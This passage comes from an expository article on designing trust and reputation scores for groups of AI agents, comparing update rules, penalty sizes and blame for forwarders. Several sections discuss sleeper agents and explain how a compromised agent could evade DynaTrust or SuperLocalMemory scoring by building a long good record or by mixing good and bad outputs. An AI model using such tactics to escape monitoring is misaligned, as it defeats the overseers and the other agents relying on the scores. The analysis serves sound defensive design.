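In the basic version, weights change only when the group as a whole is wrong. The guarantee still holds if the weights change after every question, as in the examples here.

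An agent that has made m mistakes has a weight of β^m. With β at 0.5, the researcher's first fault cuts its weight to 0.5 and the new one cuts it to 0.25. Its 18 good results do not reduce either penalty. Freund, Helmbold and Warmuth, with a co-author, found that weights built from sums of binomials give a better worst-case guarantee than this simple formula.

The guarantee limits the number of mistakes the group can make. Let n be the number of agents, m the number of mistakes made by the best of them, and M the number made by the group. Then:

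M ≤ [ln n + m × ln(1/β)] / ln[2/(1 + β)]

The proof uses an upper and a lower limit on the total weight. When the group is wrong, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer, and the system multiplies that part by β. The total therefore falls to at most (1 + β)/2 of its previous value. It started at n, so after M group mistakes it is at most n × ((1 + β)/2)^M. The total also can't be less than the best agent's weight, which is at least β^m. Combining the two limits and solving for M gives the formula.

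With four agents and β at 0.5, the group makes at most 2.41m + 4.82 mistakes, where m is the number the best agent makes. If the best agent gets 50 questions wrong out of 1,000, the group gets at most 125 wrong. This limit holds even if no one knows in advance which agent is best, and it holds for any sequence of questions and answers, including one chosen by an opponent. The beta score and the moving average have no such guarantee.

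This guarantee is modest, though, because 125 mistakes is two and a half times as many as the best agent makes. The group can do better by picking one agent at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and using that agent's answer. Littlestone and Warmuth showed that the group's expected error rate can then come arbitrarily close to the best agent's in the long run. Three decades later, *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) proved that the best possible limit on mistakes with random choice is half the best limit known for groups that don't use chance, apart from negligible terms.

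The guarantee doesn't show whether an individual agent deserves its weight. It is also of little use if all the agents make the same mistakes. Four copies of one model that fail on the same 200 questions will lose weight together, so the penalties won't change any vote. The number m counts disagreements with the recorded answer, so each time the system wrongly marks the best agent's correct answer as a mistake, the limit rises by 2.41.

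### Keeping every weight above zero

An agent whose weight is zero can never regain influence, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. Setting β to 0 turns the weighted majority into the Halving Algorithm, which excludes an agent at its first mistake. If every agent eventually errs, no agents are left to vote. With β above zero, no single mistake excludes an agent, but its weight can still become too small to affect the result.

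Suppose one of four agents answers 20 questions wrong while the other three answer them correctly. With β at 0.5, its weight falls below one millionth. Conditions then change, and it is always right while the other three are always wrong. Its weight exceeds their combined weight only after 22 more questions, and the group answers all 22 wrong.

Littlestone and Warmuth had a remedy for this, a variant that stops reducing a weight once it falls below a set fraction of the total. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, developed another, now known as fixed share. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, set it out as two updates after each question. The system first reduces the weights of agents that did badly and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. Every agent then gives up a fraction α of its weight, and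 the system divides the proceeds equally among all n agents:

new weight = (1 − α) × reduced weight + α/n

*Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) describes this as forcing each expert to share some of its weight with all the others. Every agent receives α/n, however little weight it has left. *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) points out that no weight can therefore fall below that amount. If α is zero, agents share no weight and this minimum no longer applies.

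With four agents and α at 0.04, the floor is 1 per cent of the total. If all four begin with equal shares and only the researcher gets the next question wrong, its share falls from 25 to 14.7 per cent. Once the other three agents start to fail, the agent that was wrong 20 times in a row now needs six questions to outweigh them, down from 22.

Herbster and Warmuth compared their method with an ideal choice made in hindsight, which uses the best agent for each stretch of questions. If the best agent changes k times in ℓ questions, the extra loss is at most of the order of

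k log n + k log(ℓ/k)

Roughly, the first term is the loss incurred while finding out which agent is best after each change, and the second is the loss incurred while finding out when the changes happened. Bousquet and Warmuth improved on this for groups in which the same few agents take turns at being best. Their method mixes in the agents' earlier weights instead of equal shares, so an agent that was once reliable regains its influence sooner. That would suit an agent that failed while compromised and works properly again after repair.

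The floor also applies to bad agents, so an attacker who controls one of the four agents always keeps at least 1 per cent of the vote. This does little damage in a vote if the other agents are sound, but a system that used the same weights to decide which agents may send payments would need a separate way to exclude an agent.

### A heavier weight for bad evidence

A sleeper agent behaves well until a particular trigger makes it do harm. Its good results say little about its loyalty, so Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, gave bad results much more weight than good ones. Their rule keeps a total G of good evidence and a total B of bad evidence. An audit of each interaction sets r to 1 if the interaction was safe and to 0 if it was unsafe, and then:

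G(new) = G + ω × r

B(new) = B + ω × Ψ × (1 − r)

trust = G / (G + B)

The factor ω is at least 1 and is higher for critical tasks, such as writing code. Ψ is the penalty factor. If both are 1, and G and B start at 1, the formula gives the beta score. Li and colleagues specify only that Ψ is much greater than 1, so the value of 10 used here is an illustration.

The researcher's beta score comes from G = 19 and B = 2. The new fault adds 10 to B, so trust falls from 0.905 to 19/31, or 0.613. This calculation counts the old fault once rather than ten times. If the factor of 10 had applied from the beginning, trust would have fallen from 0.633 to 0.475. A newcomer with G and B both at 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.083. That is below the 0.3 level at which DynaTrust isolates an agent and replaces it with a fresh copy, though agents in DynaTrust start with a trust score of 1.0.

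Unequal weights make sense because a fault can be stronger evidence about an agent than a good result. Suppose that honest agents fail on 1 per cent of tasks and sleeper agents on 10 per cent. A sleeper is then ten times as likely as an honest agent to produce a fault, but an honest agent is only 1.1 times as likely as a sleeper to produce a good result (99 per cent against 90). It therefore takes about 24 good results to offset one fault. The right ratio depends on how often each kind of agent fails, so a designer who doesn't know those rates has no firm basis for choosing Ψ.

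Giving faults extra weight also means that the score no longer predicts how often an agent will succeed. An honest agent with an error rate of 5 per cent will end up with a score of about 0.66, and one with an error rate of 19 per cent will eventually fall below 0.3. The score can still be useful if one bad output does as much harm as ten good outputs do good, because a score above 0.5 then means that the agent's past work has done more good than harm.

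False positives become much more harmful. The researcher needs 95 good results in a row to get back to 0.905, compared with ten under the beta system. The best automated attribution method still identified the wrong agent in nearly a third of cases on the Who&When logs, so many of the agents facing that long recovery would have done nothing wrong.

The rule also has a weakness against the attackers it is meant for. Li and colleagues write that a single malicious action, detected with high confidence, can make trust collapse. Under their equations, this happens only if the agent's record is short or Ψ is very large. For an agent with 1,000 good results, a fault with a weight of 10 lowers trust from 0.999 to 0.989, and it takes 234 such faults to bring trust below 0.3. A sleeper agent could therefore protect itself by building a long record of good results before it attacks, because the equations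 do not discount old results. Li and colleagues report good results for DynaTrust as a whole, but the update rule is only one of its several parts.

### The same fault under each rule

The table shows how the new fault affects the researcher's score and a newcomer's. The recovery column gives the number of consecutive good results the researcher needs to regain its pre-fault score.

| Rule | Researcher | Newcomer | Recovery | Can it reach zero? |
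|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.905 → 0.864 | 0.5 → 0.333 | 10 | No |
| Moving average, a = 0.1 | 0.832 → 0.749 | 0.5 → 0.45 | 4 | Only if a = 1 |
| Weighted majority, β = 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.25 | 1 → 0.5 | Never | Only if β = 0 |
| Fixed share, four equal agents, α = 0.04 | 25% → 14.7% | 25% → 14.7% | Half the loss after 17 | No, 1% is the minimum |
| Asymmetric beta, factor of 10 | 0.905 → 0.613 | 0.5 → 0.083 | 95 | No |

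These rules score agents on different scales. In the weighted majority, the researcher's weight of 0.25 matters only relative to the other agents' weights and doesn't mean that it succeeds a quarter of the time. An agent in that system can never raise its own weight, but it gains influence whenever the others make mistakes. The recovery figure for fixed share assumes that all four agents answer correctly from then on.

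None of these scores reaches zero at the settings shown, but some come close much sooner than others. After 20 new faults in a row, the researcher would have a beta score of 0.46, a moving average of 0.10 and an asymmetric score of 0.09. Its weight in the weighted majority would be about half a millionth.

A designer who changes the rule has to set the thresholds again, because a threshold that works with one rule may be far too strict with another. If the researcher needs a score of 0.8 to keep its tasks, the same fault and record let it keep them under the beta system but not under the moving average or the asymmetric rule.

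The rules make different assumptions about how faults arise. The beta score fits an agent that fails at a steady rate, through chance or a lasting lack of ability, so that old results are as informative as new ones. A moving average suits an agent whose error rate changes better, perhaps because its operator has switched to a new model or an attacker has taken control. The weighted majority needs no theory of faults, but it needs correct answers to learn from and at least one agent that is usually right. Fixed share allows different agents to be the reliable one at different times. The asymmetric rule makes sense if good behaviour is easy to fake and honest agents rarely fail.

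Since the researcher's fault could have any of these causes, one score may not be enough. A system could keep a beta score to estimate ability and a moving average to flag recent failures. If an agent with 1,000 good results then fails three times in a row, its beta score is still 0.996, but its moving average drops to 0.73. A gap that wide is a reason to check whether the agent has been compromised before giving it more work.

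## How large should a penalty be, and what should limit it?

The same fault lowers the researcher's beta score by 0.04 and its score under the asymmetric rule by 0.29. The right penalty depends on whether the score is meant as an estimate or a sanction.

When a reputation score estimates how reliable an agent is, the evidence determines how far each result should move it, once the designer has decided what to assume about new agents and how quickly agents change. A bigger drop would make the estimate less accurate. The size of the drop shouldn't depend on how much harm the fault did. A false sales figure that costs a client a million pounds is no better evidence of the agent's error rate than one that nobody reads. Harm matters later, when the system decides what an agent with that score may do. A success rate of 90 per cent may be good enough for drafting notes but not for sending payments.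 Some faults deserve a bigger drop because honest agents hardly ever commit them. For example, copying a password into a public report suggests that an attacker has taken control of the agent.

For a sanction, the size depends on what the agent's operator could gain by misconduct.

### The loss that deters misconduct

Let G be the gain from one act of misconduct, p the chance that it leads to a penalty, and L the loss that the penalty causes. Misconduct doesn't pay if the expected loss exceeds the gain:

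p × L > G, or L > G/p

Suppose an operator earns £100 by having the researcher insert a false figure, and the system penalises a quarter of such acts. Each penalty then has to cost the operator more than £400 to make the act unprofitable on average.

The chance of a penalty is usually the product of several probabilities. *Collusion* (2025), a set of university course notes on cartels, describes a model in which a competition authority opens an investigation with one probability and finds proof with another. With a group of agents, the auditor also has to identify the right one. If a system audits half of all reports, detects 80 per cent of the false figures in them and identifies the right agent in 69 per cent of those cases, p is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.69, or 0.276, and the loss has to exceed £362.

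Wrongful penalties push the figure up further. If an honest agent draws a penalty with probability q, its operator loses q × L on average, so honesty pays only if

(p − q) × L > G

With p at 25 per cent and q at 5 per cent, the loss has to exceed £500 instead of £400, and an honest operator pays an average of £25 per report because of mistaken blame. If the auditor blamed honest and dishonest agents equally often, no penalty, however large, would deter anyone.

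L is the money or work an operator loses when the score drops, so if the drop crosses no threshold, L is zero. The amount an operator can lose is also limited. If the researcher's future work is worth £300, even permanent exclusion falls short of the £400 needed in the first example. The designer then has to catch more misconduct (at a detection rate of 50 per cent, a loss of £200 would be enough) or reduce what misconduct can earn.

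### Why noisy monitoring punishes honest behaviour

The classic analysis of sanctions under noisy monitoring concerns cartels, groups of firms that agree to restrict output so that prices stay high. In the model of Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce. A low price may mean that a firm has cheated by producing more than its share, or merely that demand is weak. The firms therefore follow a fixed plan:

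1. They agree on a trigger price.
2. As long as the market price stays at or above it, each firm produces its restricted share.
3. If the price falls below it, all firms produce more for a fixed period, at the level they would choose without an agreement, and profits drop.
4. They then return to their restricted shares.

A firm that cheats earns more immediately but makes the price more likely to fall below the trigger. The plan works if the extra profit from producing slightly more equals the added probability of a punishment period times the profit the firm would lose in it. This is the earlier condition with p − q, applied to small changes in output.

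Under such a plan no firm cheats, and every firm knows it. Weak demand still sets off punishment periods, and the firms must carry them out, because cheating would be profitable if low prices had no consequences. In one numerical example, the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and each punishment lasts ten weeks. The firms then spend about a fifth of their time punishing one another even though none has cheated. Green and Porter note that these figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight industry, where they believe a cartel of this kind operated in the 1880s.

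When firms cannot single out a suspect, all of them suffer, including those not at fault. A trust score can be lowered for one agent alone, which reduces this unnecessary harm, but only as far as faults can be reliably traced to the agent responsible. Deterring dishonest agents therefore still means sometimes penalizing honest ones.

The length of the punishment determines how high that price is. In a simplified version in *Collusion*, two firms share a market in which demand disappears altogether with probability α in any period. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand has vanished or its rival has undercut it, so both firms charge prices that yield no profit for the next T periods. With δ as the value of a pound next period relative to a pound now, neither firm cheats if

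2(1 − α)δ − (1 − 2α)δ^(T+1) ≥ 1

If α is 0.1 and δ is 0.95, one period of punishment is too short to deter cheating, but two are enough. By the model's equations, the firms then earn 84 per cent of the profit they would make if they never had to punish anyone. With permanent punishment they earn only 34 per cent, because the first period without demand ends cooperation for good. Every period of punishment beyond the second loses the firms more profit to false alarms without preventing any more cheating. If demand vanishes more than half the time, no length of punishment deters cheating.

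This is a good argument for finite punishments, but it doesn't hold in general. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, let the cartel choose both the trigger price and the length of punishment. According to a 1992 account by Pearce, quoted in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2010), Porter found that permanent punishment was often best. The cartel can set the trigger price so low that weak demand rarely sets off the punishment, which allows the punishment to be drastic.

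*Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) considers a wider range of plans and finds that the best ones can use just two levels of output. Pearce explains that a compromise with more triggers and milder punishments generally does worse because the additional triggers distinguish good behaviour from bad less reliably.

For trust scores, this favours a few heavy penalties based on strong evidence over many light ones based on weak evidence. That approach helps only where strong evidence exists, such as two conflicting signed messages for the same step. If the only signal is a complaint that may be unjustified, the designer's situation is closer to the simplified model, where the shortest punishment that deters is best.

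Porter showed that a cartel's best plan generally has its firms producing more than the amount that would maximise their joint profit in a single period. They give up some profit in normal times because this weakens the temptation to cheat, so they need fewer or shorter punishments. A designer can weaken the temptation for an agent by limiting what it can gain from a single act, for example by capping each payment it may send.

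### A penalty that relies only on complaints

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for agents that sell products online. In their simulated marketplace, language models write the product listings and can invent attributes such as "fully waterproof". The platform can't check these claims and sees only how many buyers complain. The penalty rule, called CARP, updates each seller's reputation r after every round:

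new r = r + ρ × (1 − r) − P, kept between 0 and 1

P = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the complaint rate, the rule's only evidence of misconduct. It is a poor measure of dishonesty because some misled buyers never complain and, in the basic setting, 5 per cent of satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Each round, the seller regains a share ρ of the gap between its current score and a perfect score. The constant c sets the overall strength of the penalty.

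The term τ is the deadband, the complaint rate below which there is no penalty. It is about 0.075, or one and a half times the rate of mistaken complaints. A platform that doesn't know this rate can estimate it from the sellers with the fewest complaints, as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group.

The need for a deadband is clearest from a flat penalty, P = c × D. An honest seller still draws mistaken complaints at a rate p (here the probability that a satisfied buyer complains), so it loses c × p each round and regains ρ × (1 − r). Its score stops falling when the two are equal:

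ρ × (1 − r) = c × p, so r = 1 − c × p/ρ

If p is 0.05 and ρ is 0.2, a perfectly honest seller's score drifts from 1 down to 0.75 when c is 1, to 0.25 when c is 3, and to zero when c is 4 or more. A flat penalty strong enough to deter liars can therefore ruin honest sellers.

In the simulation, honest sellers kept 91 per cent of their sales under a flat penalty with c at 3, 96 per cent under a beta score, 89 per cent under CARP without its deadband, and all of them under the full CARP rule. The runs lasted only five rounds, so they may understate the damage from the first three rules. In the example above, with c at 1, the honest seller's score is still 0.83 after five rounds and has completed only two-thirds of its fall.

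A fixed deadband gives less protection to sellers with few buyers. If a seller has 20 buyers in a round, two mistaken complaints make a complaint rate of 10 per cent and trigger a penalty. If each buyer has a 5 per cent chance of complaining by mistake, an honest seller with 20 buyers is penalised in 26 per cent of rounds, compared with fewer than one in a thousand for a seller with 1,000 buyers. An agent that handles a few dozen tasks a month is like the small seller, so its deadband should be wider. For 20 buyers, a deadband of 0.15 would cut wrongful penalties to 1.6 per cent of rounds.

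The remaining term, 1 + λr, makes the penalty harsher for sellers with better reputations. With λ at about 3.6, a seller with a perfect score loses 4.6 times as much as one with a score near zero for the same excess of complaints. Yang, Wang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise a trusted seller's claims less, so its lies lead to fewer complaints. To meet the deterrence condition, they raise the penalty in proportion as the chance of detection falls. They had to assume how fast it falls rather than measure it, because the platform can't identify which buyers were misled, and λ is accurate only if that assumption is.

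The deadband also undoes part of this correction. Suppose 92 per cent of misled buyers complain about a seller with no reputation and 20 per cent complain about one with a perfect score, the same ratio of 4.6. If each seller misleads 30 per cent of its buyers, the complaint rates are 31.1 and 9.5 per cent. After subtracting the deadband and applying the multiplier, the penalties are 0.236c for the seller with no reputation and 0.092c for the trusted one. If each misleads 10 per cent of its buyers, the trusted seller's complaint rate is 6.5 per cent and it receives no penalty. Trusted sellers would still be penalised too little, though less so than without the multiplier.

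CARP does not limit how far a score can fall in one round, except at the bottom of the scale. With c at 1, a complaint rate of 30 per cent takes a seller from a perfect score to zero. The platform could choose a smaller c, but that would also weaken the penalty for ordinary lies. A separate limit on each drop would avoid that trade-off and help an honest seller who has one bad batch or receives a burst of false complaints.

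### Four kinds of bound

A cap per fault sets the largest drop in trust that one fault can cause, say 0.2. It protects an agent from a single mistaken verdict, but the system should count faults with a single cause as one. If the researcher's false 40 per cent appears in ten reports before anybody notices, ten separate penalties would make the cap useless. A cap also limits deterrence, since an operator will accept the largest possible penalty if the gain is big enough.

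A floor is the lowest score an agent can have. It lets an agent that has improved regain influence much sooner, as happens with voting weights under fixed share. The floor should apply only to the score, because an agent at the floor may still be too dangerous to hold a password.

The system can also cap the total trust it deducts across all agents for one fault. If each of the four market-report agents lost 0.1 for the false figure, the group would lose 0.4 for one error, and a chain of ten agents would lose 1.0. With a cap of 0.1, a long chain loses no more in total than a short one. The cap also stops the system from penalizing a fault twice when an audit merely repeats a complaint. It doesn't determine how to divide the penalty between the producer and the forwarders.

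Finally, a penalty can expire after a set time or number of tasks, as the punishment periods do in Green and Porter's cartel model. Expiry limits the harm from a false positive that nobody discovers. It is risky if the cause of the fault remains, because an incompetent agent will be no better when its penalty ends, and an attacker can wait it out. Counting tasks instead of days stops an attacker from doing this, but then an agent that gets no work can never recover.

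A simple rule can combine a cap with the strength of the evidence. As an illustration only:

drop = min(cap, severity × confidence × share)

Severity is the drop for a proven fault with one culprit, perhaps 0.02 for a formatting error, 0.1 for a false figure and 0.5 for a leaked password. Confidence is the probability that the finding is right, and share is the agent's part of the blame. Suppose the cap is 0.2, confidence in the finding of a false figure is 0.9, the researcher's share is 0.7 and the checker's is 0.3. The researcher loses 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.063 and the checker loses 0.027. Because the shares add up to 1, the total penalty for a fault can't exceed its severity.

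For severe faults, the cap can hide differences in the evidence. The penalty for a leaked password is 0.2 whether the estimated probability that the agent is responsible is 95 per cent or 40 per cent, because a severity of 0.5 multiplied by 0.4 reaches the cap. Applying the cap to severity before multiplying would avoid this, giving penalties of 0.19 and 0.08.

### Small steps or a steep fall

Limiting penalties and applying them in small steps protects honest agents, but it also lets a compromised agent keep its tasks, permissions and influence on other agents while its score slowly falls.

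SuperLocalMemory, a store of memories that several agents can share, shows how long this can take. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a trust score that starts at 1 and changes with every signal about an agent's conduct:

new score = old score + s/(1 + 0.01n)

Here n is the number of signals so far and s is the size of the new one, which is −0.03 if the system flags an item the agent wrote, −0.02 if the item contradicts others, and +0.015 if a memory proves correct when an agent retrieves it. By default, an agent whose score is below 0.3 can no longer write or delete memories.

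If every item a new agent writes is flagged, its score falls to 0.97 after the first item and below 0.3 only after the 27th. An agent with a full score and 1,000 earlier signals loses only 0.0027 for its first flagged item and keeps write access until about the 290th. If the system flags only half of the bad items, an agent can write at least twice as many before losing access.

Bhardwaj intends this damping to keep the score stable, but it protects an agent that an attacker has just taken over just as much. If the score can't rise above 1, most of those 1,000 signals added no new information about the agent's quality, yet they made its score 11 times harder to lower.

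A patient attacker could do even better by mixing good and bad work. Two correct memories add almost exactly what one flagged item takes away, so an agent with two correct memories for every flagged item would never fall below 0.97, even though a third of its signals would be bad.

In Bhardwaj's tests, the score detected an agent that behaved well for 100 operations and then began writing contradictory content. Its trust ended at 0.249, and no honest agent lost access. But those tests used a beta score instead of the formula above. Under the formula, an agent with 100 good signals would keep its write access until its 84th contradictory item.

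Delay is especially harmful in a shared memory because other agents may read a false item for months. SuperLocalMemory records who wrote each item, which makes it possible to isolate everything from one agent. It can't reverse decisions that other agents have already based on those items.

This is a strong case for a steep fall in trust, such as blocking an agent at its first serious fault. DynaTrust takes a milder approach of the same kind by giving more weight to bad results. The drawback of a steep fall is that it would block many honest agents. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 agents are compromised, and that an alarm goes off for 90 per cent of compromised agents and 2 per cent of honest ones. If the system blocks every agent that sets off the alarm, it will block 9 compromised agents and about 20 honest ones, so about 69 per cent of the blocked agents will be honest.

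Waiting for a second alarm lowers the share of innocent agents among those flagged to 5 per cent, if the alarms are independent. Both alarms then go off for about 8 compromised agents and, on average, fewer than one honest agent. However, waiting misses one more attacker and lets the others do harm before the second alarm. Two auditors running on the same model would reduce the innocent share much less.

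Whether to block agents at the first alarm therefore depends on how much harm blocking would prevent and cause. Let h be the harm prevented by blocking a compromised agent, and k the harm caused by blocking an honest one. With 9 compromised agents and 20 honest ones flagged, immediate blocking is worthwhile if 9h > 20k, or if h is more than about 2.2 times k. This will often be true for an agent that can send payments or write to a shared memory, but may not be for a research agent whose notes go through a reliable checker.

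The designer can lower k by making the first response temporary. After a serious alarm, the system could suspend write access and payments for a day while somebody reviews the evidence, and leave the trust score unchanged until the review is finished. If a day's suspension does an honest agent a tenth as much harm as exclusion, suspension is worthwhile once the harm it prevents exceeds 0.22k. The score can then fall by a bounded amount that matches the evidence, because lowering it is no longer the only way to stop an attack.

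## How much blame belongs to an agent that only passed a fault on?

After the researcher wrote the false 40 per cent, three more agents handled it, and if any of them had corrected it, the error would have stayed out of the report. Zhang and colleagues' rule of blaming the earliest decisive mistake would hold only the researcher responsible. That gives agents that pass work on no reason to look for errors, and it leaves no record of which of them can find one.

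### What the forwarder could have known

Forwarders can play different parts in a failure. The writer relayed the figure unchanged, with no access to the source and after the checker had approved the summary. The checker also relayed the figure, but its job was to look for errors. A forwarder can also make a fault worse. If the summariser had changed "grew by 40 per cent" to "grew by a record 40 per cent", it would be the producer of the word "record", regardless of what it had inherited. An agent can also vouch for the producer, as a coordinator would by telling the team to rely on the researcher's figures, perhaps without seeing the 40 per cent figure.

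The fairest way to tell these cases apart is by what each agent could have known. A forwarder deserves blame if it had the means to find the fault, had the task of looking for it, and would probably have found it with reasonable care. The checker meets all three conditions if it could open the source, while the writer meets none. A penalty based on what an agent actually knew would reward agents that avoid looking.

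If the score is an estimate, much of the problem disappears, because each agent's score should depend on how well it did its own job. The summariser condensed its notes faithfully, so the failed report counts in its favour. The checker's record looks much worse than before. Its 18 earlier approvals show little about its skill at finding errors, since an agent that approves everything would have the same record if those summaries were sound. The checker missed the only known error it has faced, so its beta score for error detection alone falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

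### The case for strict liability

The opposite view is that a forwarder should lose reputation for any fault it passes on, however careful it was. Lawyers call this strict liability. Its main advantage is that the system doesn't have to establish what the agent knew or whether it checked, which is often impossible from a log. It also gives forwarders, or the people who run them, a reason to check even when nobody assigned them the task.

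Suppose 5 per cent of incoming summaries contain a fault, a check costs £1 and finds 80 per cent of faults, and a penalty costs the forwarder's operator L. Without checking, the operator loses 0.05L per report on average. With checking, it pays £1 and still loses 0.01L for the faults it misses. Checking therefore pays if

0.04 × L > £1, or L > £25

If the penalty applies only to forwarders that failed to check, a careful operator pays only the £1, so checking saves money once L exceeds £20. This rule needs a smaller penalty and never penalises a careful agent, but it works only if the system can identify which agents checked. A log can show that an agent opened the source, but not that it compared the figures properly.

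Strict liability works less well in a long chain. With L at £30, the first check costs the operator that makes it £1 and saves it £1.20, leaving faults in 1 per cent of reports. A second, equally good and independent check would save only £0.24. If three forwarders all check because none of them knows what the others do, two of the checks cost more than they save. If each assumes that another has checked, none of them will check. Making one agent responsible for checking, preferably the one that can access the source most cheaply, avoids both outcomes.

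An agent can also protect itself from blame by refusing to pass on anything doubtful. That would slow the group down and could suppress a figure that is surprising but true.

### Messages to reject and messages to ignore

GossipSub, a protocol that spreads messages through blockchain networks, limits strict liability to faults that are easy to check. Ethereum's consensus layer and Filecoin both use GossipSub, according to the documentation of Base, another blockchain network. Each computer, or node, in such a network receives messages from its neighbours, forwards them to others, and keeps a score for every neighbour.

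In version 1.1, a node can accept, reject or ignore a message. It forwards a message it accepts. If it rejects a message as invalid, it drops the message and lowers the score of the neighbour that sent it. *go p2p pubsub*, the documentation of one version of the software, states that the penalty applies to the peer that forwarded the message, regardless of who wrote it. If the node ignores a message, it drops the message without penalising the neighbour, which suits messages that a well-behaved neighbour could have relayed in good faith.

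Strict liability is fair for messages with invalid signatures, because every node that checks a signature gets the same result. A neighbour that forwards such a message either didn't check it or ignored the result. Each node penalises only the neighbour that sent it the message, so nobody has to trace the message back to its author. A node that follows the rules doesn't forward the message any further.

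Protocol Labs' *Gossipsub* describes the score as a weighted sum of six values, including how many invalid messages a neighbour sends, how long it has been available, and how often it fails to forward messages that other nodes later receive. A node therefore can't protect its score by not forwarding messages. According to *peer score params*, the notes on a JavaScript version's settings, the credit a node earns for being the first to deliver messages fades over time and has an upper limit, so a node can't build up unlimited credit to offset bad messages.

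Each node keeps its scores private. Least Authority's security audit, *Gossipsub v1.1 Protocol Design + Implementation*, found that scores can still leak to other nodes and that scoring can make the links between nodes directional.

A group of language-model agents could use the same division. The system might reject a figure that differs from the stored source passage, and penalise any agent that had the passage but relayed the figure anyway. It would ignore a conclusion that goes slightly beyond the evidence, since two careful agents could disagree about it. Unfortunately, far more faults are matters of judgement among these agents than in a blockchain, where software can test most rules exactly.

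### Blame by position in the chain

When nobody knows who could have caught a fault, a system can assign blame by each agent's position in the chain of delegation. Burnett and Oren (2012), in *Sub-delegation and Trust*, studied agents that pass tasks to one another. In their example, Alice asks Bob to book a hotel, Bob asks Charlie, and Charlie asks Debbie, who books a bad one. Their intuition is that Alice should lose some trust in Bob, more in Charlie and most in Debbie.

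They simulated agents with different skills, each of which could decline a task, do it or delegate it. After every outcome, an agent updated its trust in everybody further down the chain, using one of six sets of weights:

- equal shares for all agents
- all the weight on the first agent
- all the weight on the last agent
- shares that increase along the chain
- shares that decrease along the chain
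- full weight for every agent, as if each had done the task alone

Decreasing shares and full weight appeared to produce the largest gains from tasks across the whole system. This is surprising because decreasing shares put most of the blame on Bob, the reverse of what the hotel example suggests. The likely reason is that Alice next has to decide whether to ask Bob again. His choice of helpers affects what she gets, so her score for him has to reflect it, even if he is blameless as a hotel booker. A penalty can therefore improve decisions even if it doesn't measure fault fairly.

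Burnett and Oren call full weight inherently unfair to the agents in the middle. A group can also exploit it by passing a task among its members before giving it to a reliable outsider, so that every member collects full credit for work it didn't do. With decreasing shares, each extra step reduces the credit members receive.

*Revisiting MAB based approaches to recursive delegation* (Oren, 2023) applied multi-armed bandit algorithms, which learn by trial which of several options gives the best results, to such delegation chains. Changing the standard algorithms to account for onward delegation could improve their performance.

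These results apply only partly to the market reports. Bob chose Charlie and can choose somebody else next time, but the writer didn't choose the researcher or the checker. In a fixed chain, the person who put the agents together made that choice. Lowering the writer's score for the other agents' faults therefore wouldn't help predict the writer's future choices.

### Charging the agents that depend on a faulty one

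Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, use distance from the fault in a different way. They work for Ericsson, and their proposal concerns mobile networks in which one company's agents use software tools supplied by another. When a tool turns out to be faulty, the system also lowers the scores of the tools that depend on it:

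penalty at hop h = P × γ^h

P is the original penalty and γ is the damping factor, 0.5 by default. At that setting, a direct dependant of the faulty tool loses half as much as the tool itself, dependants at the second hop lose a quarter, and those at the third lose an eighth. The penalties stop after three hops. In the proposal's example, a tool that recommends antenna settings receives a faulty update and loses 18 points out of 100. A second tool, which uses those settings to allocate network capacity, loses 9 points and drops from 95 to 86, still above the level of 70 at which the system would monitor it more closely.

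No dependant can lose more than half the original penalty for one fault. The total is another matter. If every tool has three dependants and none of them overlap, the amounts are as follows, in multiples of P:

| Hop | Loss per tool | Number of tools | Loss for all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 9 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 27 | 3.375 |

If a faulty tool lost 18 points, 39 other tools would lose 128 points between them. The combined loss grows at each hop because the number of tools triples while the penalty per tool only halves. Sharma and colleagues give a limit on the total loss, including the faulty tool's own penalty P, that equals 1.875P at these settings. That limit holds if there is one tool at each hop. With three dependants per tool, the total is 8.125P. The combined loss shrinks from hop to hop only if the damping factor γ multiplied by the number of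 dependants per tool is less than one, so γ would have to be below a third here.

A total penalty of 8.125P is excessive if the score is meant to punish one fault, but it may be right if the score is meant to estimate reliability, since a bad input can spoil the work of 39 tools as easily as that of three. In that case, each tool's loss should reflect how much it relied on the bad output. A tool that depends on five others, each of which loses 18 points for a separate fault, would fall from 95 to 50 without making a mistake.

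The evidence comes from 200 simulation runs, in which the researchers compared the tools that the spreading penalties had restricted with those whose work had actually deteriorated. The penalties restricted 91.7 per cent of the affected tools, but 31.7 per cent of the restricted tools had nothing wrong with them. These figures may overstate how well the penalties work, because each tool they reached had a separate 0.3 probability of being damaged by the experiment. A rule that restricted those tools at random would therefore have been right in at least about 30 per cent of cases.

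Damping factors of 0.7 to 0.9 produced a smaller share of false positives than factors of 0.1 to 0.3 (between 19.5 and 25.2 per cent, compared with about 37 per cent). They also affected more tools per fault (0.55 to 0.64, compared with 0.18 to 0.29). Multiplying the two suggests that the higher factors did not reduce the number of tools wrongly penalised per fault, and may have increased it (0.11 to 0.16, compared with roughly 0.07 to 0.11).

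In the same proposal, the system responds to a fault by searching a log of everything the tool did in the previous 72 hours. For the antenna tool, this search finds 847 changes to the settings of 12 cells. A system with such a log could apply a more precise rule, lowering the scores only of tools that used the faulty output in that period rather than of every tool that could have used it.

### Charging the agents that vouched for the producer

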